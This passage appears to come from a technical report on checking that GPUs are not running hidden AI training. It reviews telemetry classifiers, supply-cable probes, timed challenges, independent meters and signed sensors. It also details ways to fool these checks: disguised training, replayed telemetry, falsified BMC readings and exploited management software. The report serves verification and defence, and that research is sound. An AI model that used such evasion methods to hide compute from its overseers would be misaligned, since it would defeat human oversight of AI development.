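*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests how much NVML alone can reveal. The researchers recorded nine readings once a second: power, temperature, GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the GPU. None of these exposes a model's weights or training data. They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs covered AI training, AI inference, scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idling.

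They then fitted a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, to determine from 30 seconds of readings whether the work is AI and, if so, whether it is training. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It was also at least 99% accurate on undisguised work run on GPU models that were not in its examples.

Training leaves a physical trace because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. Inference runs data through the model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An operator can spread this extra work out or do less of it, but cannot train the model without it.

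A single snapshot is not enough to identify training, because inference can also use a GPU very intensively. In a separate test, 101 of 286 non-training setups fell within training's range for calculations per byte of memory traffic, a standard measure. The classifier therefore relies on how readings change over time, and it ignores absolute levels of power and memory use when separating training from inference. Multiplying every power reading by 0.4, as in the earlier example of a false scaling factor, would preserve the pattern of rises and falls during training, so this stage might still classify the workload correctly.

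The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows that contained no training. At 120 windows per GPU per hour, a verifier monitoring 1,000 GPUs that only ran inference would get about 3,600 false flags an hour. The verifier could reduce these by raising the threshold or waiting for several flags in a row, but either change would make some hidden training easier to miss.

### Detection of disguised training

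Rahman and Tajdari also played the part of an operator trying to hide training. Over five rounds, they designed 20 families of disguises and refitted the classifier with examples of each. Once it had seen a disguise, it detected it every time. To test it on unfamiliar ones, they left out one family at a time:

| What the classifier had to recognize | Result |
|---|---|
| All runs, ordinary and disguised | 98.2% accuracy |
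| Unseen disguises, designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% on average |
| All unseen disguises | 92.2% on average |
| Unseen disguises, designed with access to an earlier classifier | 43% and 87% for the two families |
| Unseen disguises for training across several GPUs | 99.6% to 100% |

The last result is encouraging because developers train large models on many GPUs at once. However, the researchers used no more than eight GPUs, all in one server, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. They also tested only disguises written in PyTorch, a common AI framework. An operator who wrote lower-level GPU code might disguise training better.

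A verifier would get many chances to notice a months-long training run, so a 43% detection rate does not mean that such a run would usually escape. But the chances are not independent, because if the classifier misses a disguised run once, it may well miss the same disguise again on the same hardware.

### The condition that the readings are true

All these results assume that the operator cannot alter the NVML readings or send made-up ones to the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari state this condition openly and say that software alone cannot enforce it. They name three requirements for a working system:

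1. **A protected read path.** The monitoring program must get its readings from a source that the operator cannot change. Otherwise, software with enough rights on the host could simply return false values.
2. **Signed telemetry.** A key held in hardware must sign the readings, so that nobody can replace them on the way to the verifier. The system must also prevent someone from sending an old recording again.
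3. **Verified monitoring software.** The verifier needs evidence that the right program is running. An altered classifier could label everything as inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator could record readings during permitted work, such as inference, and replay them while the GPU did something else. Recordings are a serious threat because their readings, unlike invented ones, already change realistically and agree with one another. A better classifier would not help, because it would correctly identify the recording as inference.

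Commercial GPUs do not yet meet these requirements. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that a host with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed usage log. Attestation could help with the third requirement by identifying the software.

The condition is easier to meet when the suspect is a cloud customer. Rahman and Tajdari consider a customer who controls programs on a rented GPU but not the host's operating system, so the cloud company can take the readings itself. A customer who rents a whole server usually controls the operating system too, so they pose much the same problem as a dishonest operator.

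The researchers made one check on NVML from outside the computer. They connected a desktop with an RTX 5080 GPU to a power-measuring plug and ran 49 workloads. For the undisguised ones, the readings fitted

wall power = 0.97 × NVML power + 76 watts

so an NVML reading of 300 watts would correspond to about 367 watts at the wall. The typical error was 38 watts. This is good evidence that NVML was accurate on that machine, where nobody was falsifying it. The plug also revealed something NVML could not. Several disguises made the main processor work hard, so the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts instead of the usual 68 to 80.

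### What a compromised BMC could do to the detector

A compromised BMC does not by itself defeat this detector, because NVML readings travel in-band rather than through the BMC. An intruder on the BMC would first have to get into the host, which researchers have demonstrated on HPE's iLO 4 but not on a current AI server. A dishonest operator already controls the host and would not need the BMC.

The BMC would matter much more if a verifier fed the detector out-of-band readings to avoid trusting the host, because the BMC could then change the detector's input directly. Rahman and Tajdari used nine GPU readings and did not test a detector limited to power and temperature, the only two of the nine that NVIDIA documents for its BMCs.

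Signing readings inside the GPU could protect both paths, because neither the host nor the BMC could then change a reading, although either could withhold it. If the host's software or the BMC added the signature instead, whoever controlled that component could have it sign a false value. Even a reading signed by the GPU could be false if the sensor were inaccurate or the GPU's firmware misreported its output.

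### A probe on the GPU's supply cable

A verifier can avoid relying on the server's reports by measuring the GPU's current with its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200. The probe senses changes in current without being part of the circuit. They sampled it about 10 million times a second and recorded 930 five-second traces of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training.

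Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen. It detected at least 99% of training under three of four unseen disguises, and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised the lowest figure to at least 98%. The two studies used different hardware and disguises, so these rates do not show which method is better. Gargiulo and Kulp give the earlier study's average on unseen disguises as 98.2%, but that study, by Rahman and Tajdari, reports 95.2%, or 92.2% with the hardest disguises included.

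The probe needs physical access and probably continuing supervision, since an operator might tamper with it, but false NVML or BMC readings don't affect it. To evade detection, an operator has to change what the GPU does, and the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which the researchers report the loss.

### Checking the operator's declaration

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to check whether GPUs were running the work their operator had declared. Unlike the classifiers described so far, which learn to recognize training, Kimpson's program learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of disguised workloads.

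The verifier first makes a reference recording of the declared work, which in Kimpson's experiment was reading prompts, generating text and idling. The program then scores each five-second window by how unusual it is. It flags a window if its score is higher than 95% of the scores from a separate set of recordings of declared work. An alarm starts when the program flags three of five consecutive windows, which start one second apart.

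The November 2026 study used 23.4 hours of data from one H200. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of these, an alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counted them as detections because the program rarely flagged the gaps between training periods.

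The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for more than eight of those hours. Less than half an hour of the test was text generation. The program raised no false alarms in that time, but the true rate during text generation could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, a verifier monitoring thousands of GPUs would get far more alarms than it could investigate by hand.

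An alarm also means only that the GPU ran something undeclared. Matrix multiplication and other non-AI test programs set off the alarm almost continuously because nobody had declared them. Kimpson compares this with nuclear inspections, where an anomaly leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

The method avoids a weakness of ordinary classifiers, which may not recognize permitted work on a new setup. Kimpson refitted two classifiers on Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces and tested them on his own recordings. One missed a hidden training run completely, while the other caught it but labeled all the permitted prompt reading as training.

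### How a bad reference recording hides training

The reference recording is the weak point of Kimpson's method, because the operator controls the GPU when the verifier makes the recording. A verifier who measured the normal gap between server and meter readings, as on Summit, would have the same problem.

Some mistakes in the reference are easy to notice. When Kimpson left out idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, so a verifier would quickly know that something was wrong.

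Other mistakes trigger no alarm. In another test, the program learned only from text generation, but the recordings used to set its threshold also included idling. Idling scored as very unusual, which pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The program then missed all 188 training periods, but its record looked perfect because it raised no alarms on declared work.

Training during the reference recording causes a similar failure. Kimpson's threshold came from 340 windows of declared work. After 18 windows of training were added, training made up just over 5% of the 358 windows. The program flags only scores above the 95th percentile, so the threshold rose into the range of the training scores. Detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell from 100% to zero.

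A verifier can test the monitor by running known training and checking that it raises an alarm. This would have exposed the mistake with idling, because the program then flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows. It would have missed the 18 added windows, because the program still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. The test must therefore use training that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden training might.

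Kimpson also advises verifiers to witness the reference recording and spread it over several sessions. In a small check, the detector flagged 29% of normal text generation on other days when its reference came from one session. The experiment used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and none of the disguises adapted to the detector. A company that serves many models would have far more declared work to record, and nobody has tested how well the method works with that much.

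### Timed challenges when nothing on the server is trusted

Monfared and colleagues consider the case in which neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy and the verifier has no probe. The verifier sends the GPU a problem instead of requesting a reading, then times the answer, which arrives late if the GPU is busy with other work.

One version uses puzzles that a GPU can solve only by repeated guessing. If it makes R guesses a second and each has a probability p of being right, the average solving time is

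1 ÷ (R × p)

If an idle GPU makes 8 million guesses a second and one guess in 16 million succeeds, it finds an answer in 2 seconds on average, or 4 if other work takes half its capacity. Timing one answer is not very informative, because luck makes individual times vary as much as the average itself. The average of 25 answers varies by only about a fifth, which is enough to tell 2 seconds from 4. The researchers also tested puzzles that require many steps in a fixed order and others based on multiplying large matrices, the main operation in AI. All these puzzles use considerable power and slow down legitimate work if the verifier sends them continuously.

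A test of the GPU's memory is less disruptive. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then sends challenges at unpredictable times that the GPU needs the stored data to answer. If the operator has moved the data into the host's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection, which added more than 350 milliseconds in the experiment. When the researchers ran a 72-billion-parameter model, it displaced some of the data and caused a visible delay.

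False telemetry does not help an operator pass these tests if the verifier times the answers with its own clock. A compromised BMC or host could delay a correct answer but could not make the GPU produce one sooner. Another GPU of the same model might answer in its place, and Monfared and colleagues accept this in their design. A verifier who wanted to check one particular GPU would need another way to identify it.

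The researchers describe their measurements as indicators, not cryptographic proof. They leave formal thresholds to future work and do not measure how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one. They used inference as the competing workload, so their results show that a GPU was busy but not that a verifier could recognize training. The memory test is best suited to chips the operator has declared idle, since it occupies memory that a permitted model might need.

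### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Each could in principle verify an agreement on its own, and several together would provide backup if one failed. The layers differ in how much they depend on the equipment under inspection:

| Layer | Evidence | Dependence on the monitored server |
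|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Signed records of what a chip computed | The monitored chips produce the records |
| Network taps | Data that chips or servers exchange | Separate devices copy the data |
| Analog sensors | Power, temperature or similar measurements | Separate sensors take the measurements |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | None |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | None |
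| National intelligence | Information that states gather themselves | None that the method requires |

Only the on-chip layer relies by design on evidence that the monitored server produces about itself. It requires secure boot and signed records instead of simply trusting ordinary NVML readings, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough for this. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in comparable security technologies from Intel and AMD.

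Rahman and Tajdari present their detector as evidence for built-in monitoring. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of classification useful as a supplement but too coarse to verify compliance with an agreement's rules by itself. It may show that a GPU was used for training, but not which model it trained or whether that model passed a required safety test.

The two studies that used current probes belong with the analog sensors. Kimpson's method closely matches Baker and colleagues' option of comparing a chip's physical signature with its declared work. The timed challenges fit none of the six options neatly, because they use the suspect GPU but do not rely on its security features.

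The analog layer also includes a method for accounting for computing time. The verifier reruns parts of the declared work on trusted chips to check that the operator really did it, then calculates how long it should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

Suppose a chip can perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour and normally achieves half of that. Declared work of 1.8 × 10²¹ operations would take 1,000 chip-hours. If sensors recorded 1,500 hours of activity, the operator would have to explain the other 500. The estimate is imprecise because utilization varies widely, so a small amount of hidden work could go undetected.

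Independent sensors are expensive to deploy at this scale. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise measurements could require a sensor for every AI chip, and therefore millions of sensors that both sides have inspected. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. An operator might offer the BMC's power readings instead, since they already cover every server, but the verifier would then lose the independence of the analog layer.

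## Which readings one compromised management plane could falsify

An intruder who controls a fleet's BMCs could falsify every reading that leaves through them, including relayed GPU power and temperature. NVML readings would stay accurate unless the intruder also got into the hosts, which researchers have shown on an older HPE server but not on a current AI server. Meters outside the servers would still read correctly. A dishonest operator controls both the hosts and the BMCs, so it could falsify every host-reported metric without breaking into anything.

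### The readings one by one

Here, controlling a BMC means being able to run one's own code on it. An ordinary administrator account may be enough to make some of these changes, depending on which override functions the manufacturer left available.

| Reading | Path to the verifier | Is control of the BMC enough? | What more a forger needs | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | Power supply or supply-line chip, BMC, collector | Yes | Believable changes over time | Rack or feeder meter |
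| Temperatures | Board sensors, BMC, collector | Yes | Values that fit the reported power | Thermometer behind the rack, cooling-water temperature |
| Fan speed | Fan, BMC, collector | Yes, and the BMC can change the real speed | Values that fit the temperatures | Exhaust temperature, inspection on site |
| Firmware version | The BMC's own statement | Yes | Nothing, if nobody requests attestation | Attestation by a separate chip, direct reading of the flash chip |
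| Event logs | BMC storage, sometimes with copies on a collector | Yes, for new entries and logs still on the BMC | Control of the collector, to change earlier copies | Copies the verifier already holds |
| Out-of-band GPU readings | GPU, BMC, collector | Yes | Values that fit NVML, if the verifier sees both | NVML, a probe on the GPU's supply cable |
| NVML readings | GPU, driver, host software, collector | No | Control of the host | Out-of-band GPU readings, a supply-cable probe |
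| Rack and feeder meters | Meter, facility monitoring system | No | Control of the meter or the monitoring system | A second meter further upstream |
| Verifier-owned sensors | Sensor, verifier's own recorder | No | Physical tampering, or a disguised workload | Seals, cameras, tests with a known load |

The evidence that a compromised BMC could falsify readings is strongest for firmware versions and update logs, because the attackers behind iLOBleed falsified both on working servers. For power, temperature and fan speed, the evidence is built-in override functions and developers' tests on their own machines. For out-of-band GPU readings, the only evidence is that the BMC relays them and could send a different number from the one it received.

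A disagreement between power readings is evidence of tampering only if it is larger than the normal error. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) cites research that found severe errors in Dell's IPMI power readings, which Dell had documented as accurate to 1%. The cause was aliasing, which occurs when a sensor samples too slowly to follow a changing load. NVML can also be wrong without tampering. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) describes an earlier comparison in which NVML's energy figures differed from an external meter's by as much as 73%.

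### An outsider and a dishonest operator

An outsider must first get into the BMCs, for example through a login flaw, a guessed password or a compromised host that can reach them. The outsider might want to hide stolen computing time, or to make an honest operator look guilty by raising the reported power of servers the operator had declared idle. An independent meter would then protect the operator as much as the verifier.

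A dishonest operator already has the administrator accounts, so the MegaRAC login bypass gives it nothing new. The flaws in Supermicro's signature checks, however, let it run altered firmware. An operator that builds its own BMC firmware and holds the signing key can do that without such a flaw.

The operator could also leave every BMC untouched and edit the readings in its own database before sending them to the verifier. Attestation would then correctly report genuine firmware on every server. The operator could edit the records of its own rack and feeder meters in the same way. To prevent this, the verifier would have to collect the readings itself, or receive them with a signature that the sensor or chip added before the operator's software handled them.

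Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state. They expect it to be difficult to identify what such a state's chips are doing from measurements such as power. They suggest that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready.

Employees might also expose a false record. Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblowers and interviews could reveal attempts to get around technical checks, but how well this works depends on how many people are involved in the attempt. They note that the paper on Meta's Llama 3 model lists 529 contributors. A management plane lets a few administrators act on thousands of servers, so the falsification might involve far fewer people than the training it hides.

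### From one BMC to the whole fleet

An intruder who controls one BMC is hard to detect from outside but can hide very little. If one 10-kilowatt server in a 10-megawatt group were falsely reported as off, the group's reported power would fall by only 0.1%. To hide a large training run, an intruder would have to falsify readings from many servers, which they could do through shared passwords, fleet-management software or the computers that collect the readings.

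Shared passwords are an old problem. Farmer wrote that operators manage servers in groups of thousands or more, typically with one or two passwords per group, and often leave those passwords unchanged for years. CISA's 2013 alert gave the same warning and added that few tools could detect a compromised BMC. An intruder who stole all the credentials would still have to change the readings server by server, and the BMCs might log the new sessions.

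Management software offers a faster route, and attackers have exploited one such program. HPE's OneView lets administrators manage servers and their firmware from a single dashboard. In December 2025, HPE fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code on OneView without logging in. ITPro's *A critical HPE OneView flaw is being exploited in the wild* reports that the flaw had the maximum severity score. MITRE's *CVE-2025-37164* classes it as code injection, in which a program runs an outsider's instructions, and records that CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on January 7, 2026.

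According to Help Net Security's *Recently fixed HPE OneView flaw is being exploited (CVE-2025-37164)* (2026), a ready-made attack module for the flaw appeared on December 19, three days after HPE's first fix. By mid-January, a botnet was exploiting the flaw automatically. Researchers at the security company Rapid7 warned that an intruder could gain "centralized control over servers, firmware, and lifecycle management at scale". None of these reports mentions false telemetry or describes what the attackers did with the servers.

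As with OpenStack's Ironic, isolating the BMCs would not stop an intruder who had compromised OneView. Firmware signatures would still help, because an intruder who controlled the update server could install only images that the BMCs accepted, though these might include older releases with known flaws.

Changing the readings at the collector takes the least work. It requires no altered firmware and no BMC password, and the collector already holds the readings that an intruder would need to keep consistent. But the BMCs would still report the true values, so a verifier could expose the fraud by querying a random sample of BMCs directly. That check would fail if the intruder had altered the BMCs.

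### Illustration: three readings with a shared cause

Suppose a verifier receives a server's power, temperature and GPU power, and each reading has a 5% chance of being false. If the three fail independently, the chance that all are false is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125%, which is one in 8,000. If a single cause, such as a compromised BMC, accounts for the whole risk, all three are false 5% of the time. That is 400 times as often.

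A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose half of each reading's risk comes from a shared cause that falsifies all three, and the rest comes from separate causes. The shared cause makes all three false 2.5% of the time. The separate causes rarely coincide, so they add only about 0.002 percentage points to that.

More readings from the same BMC would barely reduce that 2.5% risk. A fourth reading from a separate path, with an independent 5% risk, would reduce it to 0.025 × 0.05, or about 0.125%. A verifier with money for one more measurement should therefore spend it on a separate path.

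These percentages are invented, and they fit an outsider better than an operator because an outsider may not find a way in. For an operator, the shared cause is its own decision to cheat, and once it decides to, it can falsify every reading it controls.

### Illustration: 1,000 servers behind a feeder meter

Suppose 1,000 servers each draw 10 kilowatts but report 6. The reports add up to 6 megawatts while the feeder meter shows 10, a 40% gap that no ordinary sensor error would explain. The load might be spread over several feeders, but each meter would still show its share of the gap. On Meta's site, where a main switchboard supplies about 2.7 megawatts of computing equipment, 10 megawatts would need at least four switchboards.

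Suppose 1,000 servers each draw 10 kilowatts but report 9.7, understating their power by 3%. Their reported total would be 0.3 megawatts too low, enough to run 30 of the servers. That difference could be ordinary measurement error. The server specification of ENERGY STAR, the US energy-efficiency label, allows a certified server's power reading to be off by up to 5% and its inlet temperature reading by up to 2 °C. The program assesses this accuracy from component datasheets or, where those lack the data, from the manufacturer's declaration. If all 1,000 servers had the same design and read 5% low, their reported total would be 0.5 megawatts too low without any tampering.

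On Summit, the servers' power reports differed from the meter readings by 11% on average and were usually too high. An operator could use such a bias to hide busy servers. If the 1,000 servers normally overstated their power by 11%, their unaltered reports would total 11.1 megawatts when the meter read 10. If the operator made 100 busy servers report that they were off, the total would fall to 9.99 megawatts, which is closer to the meter reading. Only a verifier who already knew the normal gap between the feeder's meter and the servers' reports would notice.

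A feeder meter also cannot show which servers did the work. If 500 servers train a model at 10 kilowatts each while another 500 idle at 2, the total is 6 megawatts. The operator could swap the two groups' readings without changing that total. Meters on individual racks would reveal the swap, unless each rack held both busy and idle servers.

A 3% error matters more in a larger fleet. In a cluster like Meta's, with about 83,000 GPUs, it could hide the power use of roughly 2,500. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so an agreement might cover projects close to that size. More accurate meters would reduce the problem. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* notes that some rack power strips measure energy to within 1%, although the researchers found no published accuracy for the IBM strip they used.

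### What an accurate meter cannot tell

Even a perfect meter measures only energy, and the same energy can pay for very different amounts of computation. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values that the chip multiplies and its voltage, all of which the operator can influence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate the most hidden work that a trusted power record might fail to rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity:

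hidden share = h × (r₁ − r₂) ÷ r₃ + s

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The highest and lowest energy per declared operation are r₁ and r₂, the lowest energy per hidden operation is r₃, and s allows for uncertainty about idle power. On NVIDIA A100 GPUs, the researchers put these energies at 2.19, 1.10 and 0.51 picojoules. The worst case occurs when h is 0.42 and s about 0.26:

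0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16

The hidden share can exceed 1 because the chip's peak speed for the hidden work, which uses a simpler 8-bit format, is twice its peak for the declared work. The hidden work must also fit into the remaining 58% of the time, which at double speed again gives a limit of 1.16.

A real operator may not be able to reach this upper limit. In a test on a real GPU, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of its capacity while using the same energy as an honest run. The hidden operations that use the least energy also multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. If the verifier reruns the declared work to measure its energy, and assumes that the hidden work resembles layers of a real language model, the limit falls to about 7%. But rerunning helps only if the verifier knows what clock speed the operator used, and Kimpson and colleagues say that nobody has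 a practical way to confirm it yet. Without that confirmation, the limit stays close to a whole machine's capacity.

Changes in power over time can reveal more than the total. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that searches a facility's power supply for the pulses of a large training job, which come about once a second. On simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with false alarms on 1% of permitted work. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The power supplies on Meta's racks average over a full second, which would blur the pulses, so a verifier would probably need new meters.

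The best disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the program still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model with this disguise.

Filling the pauses between bursts of work did not defeat the detector in simulation, but Meta's smoothing software removed the pulses completely on a real cluster. The detector needs testing on real traces before a verifier relies on it. Kimpson and colleagues also leave out energy storage large enough to flatten the load, and such storage would erase the rhythm before it reached the meter.

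### Separately owned meters

A meter that the verifier owns is the most direct remedy for shared telemetry, because neither the BMC nor the host handles its readings. The cost depends on how closely the verifier wants to look. Meta's site has five buildings, each with four halls and three main switchboards per hall. Dividing its GPUs evenly gives these approximate numbers:

| Position of the meters | Meters needed | GPUs behind each |
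|---|---|---|
| Main switchboards | 60 | 1,400 |
| Power panels | 580 or more | Up to 144 |
| GPU racks | 2,300 | 36 |
| Individual GPUs | 83,000 | 1 |

Sixty meters would be enough to detect a fleet understating its power use by 40%. They could not show which racks were busy, and a small misstatement would be easier to hide. One meter per rack looks like a reasonable compromise, though nobody has published a tested price for installing and securing that many.

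The meters need protection against tampering because the operator will have physical access to them for most of the year. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras, which data centers already use and inspectors could check on site. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), add that people have apparently broken some Cold War tamper-evident seals. They think doing so unnoticed across a large share of a data center would be much harder.

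### Signing at the sensor

Signing inside the GPU would protect its readings from both the host and the BMC. A power supply or measuring chip would need its own secret key to protect server power readings in the same way.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that building new security hardware into all the leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. New firmware for existing chips would be quicker, but it would need the chipmaker's cooperation. They also warn that an attacker with physical access to a chip may be able to make it accept altered code by disturbing its voltage while it checks a signature.

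An operator might also route part of a server's current around a power sensor, which would then sign an accurate measurement of only part of the load, so a verifier would still need to occasionally compare the sensor's readings with those of a separate meter.

### Varied firmware

Varied firmware limits what an outsider can do with one flaw, but the operator would have more updates to test and its staff would have more systems to learn. The benefit would also be small if one program held the passwords for all the controllers, because an intruder in that program could log in to every brand without exploiting a firmware flaw.

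Petrie and Aarne propose a similar precaution for the processors that would check AI chips. Three processors from different makers would run the same check and decide by majority vote. If each had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two were would be about 0.7%. But all three would reach the same wrong answer if they relied on one false power reading. The extra processors also give a saboteur more chances to interfere with the chip's work.

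Varied firmware is mainly worth paying for when the verifier trusts the operator but fears an outside attack.

### A separate security module

FlexHEG would add a processor that checks what an AI chip is doing, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering. One option is to put this processor in a Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), a plug-in board that handles server management and security and can be replaced without replacing the motherboard. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA's NVL72 rack systems use a slightly smaller version with the same electrical connections.

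The module already has access to information such as power use, and changing the module should not disrupt the AI chips much. But Petrie and Aarne warn that it is not on the main data path, so its "data readings may be easier for an attacker to spoof". A secure module could correctly process and sign a power reading that was false when it arrived. The warning is their judgment about the design, and they do not report testing it.

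They see more promise in the network card, because large training jobs have to send data through it. A checking processor there could observe the traffic directly and stop a job that broke the rules. An operator could send false sensor readings to a control module while training continued normally, but could not bypass the network card without disrupting training.

Petrie and Aarne also list power as a measurement that is hard to falsify without physical changes. That is reasonable when the checking processor measures the power itself, inside the protected enclosure, but not when an ordinary BMC reports the figure, because software on the BMC can change it. They also recommend using several independent sources, and readings from a single BMC are not independent of each other.

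The cost of FlexHEG is uncertain because the full system does not exist yet. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that AI developers would ordinarily consider an extra cost of 1% to 2% a significant burden. That threshold might rise to 5% if regulation required the system, and to 20% with strong support from senior leaders. These are estimates of what developers might tolerate, and the actual cost could be higher.

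### Monitoring the data that leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different remedy, which records a hash of all the data that enters or leaves an AI cluster and doesn't use power readings. An auditor could later ask for the original data, confirm that it matches the hash, and have a secure facility check it against the agreement. The aim is to stop an operator from secretly taking the results of undeclared work out of the cluster.

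Passive splitters would copy the signals from optical cables, and the design needs no processor that both sides trust. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. Equipping a working data center would cost more, but they do not estimate how much.

False power readings would not affect this method, but the management network could, because it is another connection between the cluster and the outside world. A compromised BMC with access to its host could use that network to send data out, so the device would have to cover the BMCs' network cables as well as those carrying the servers' ordinary traffic.
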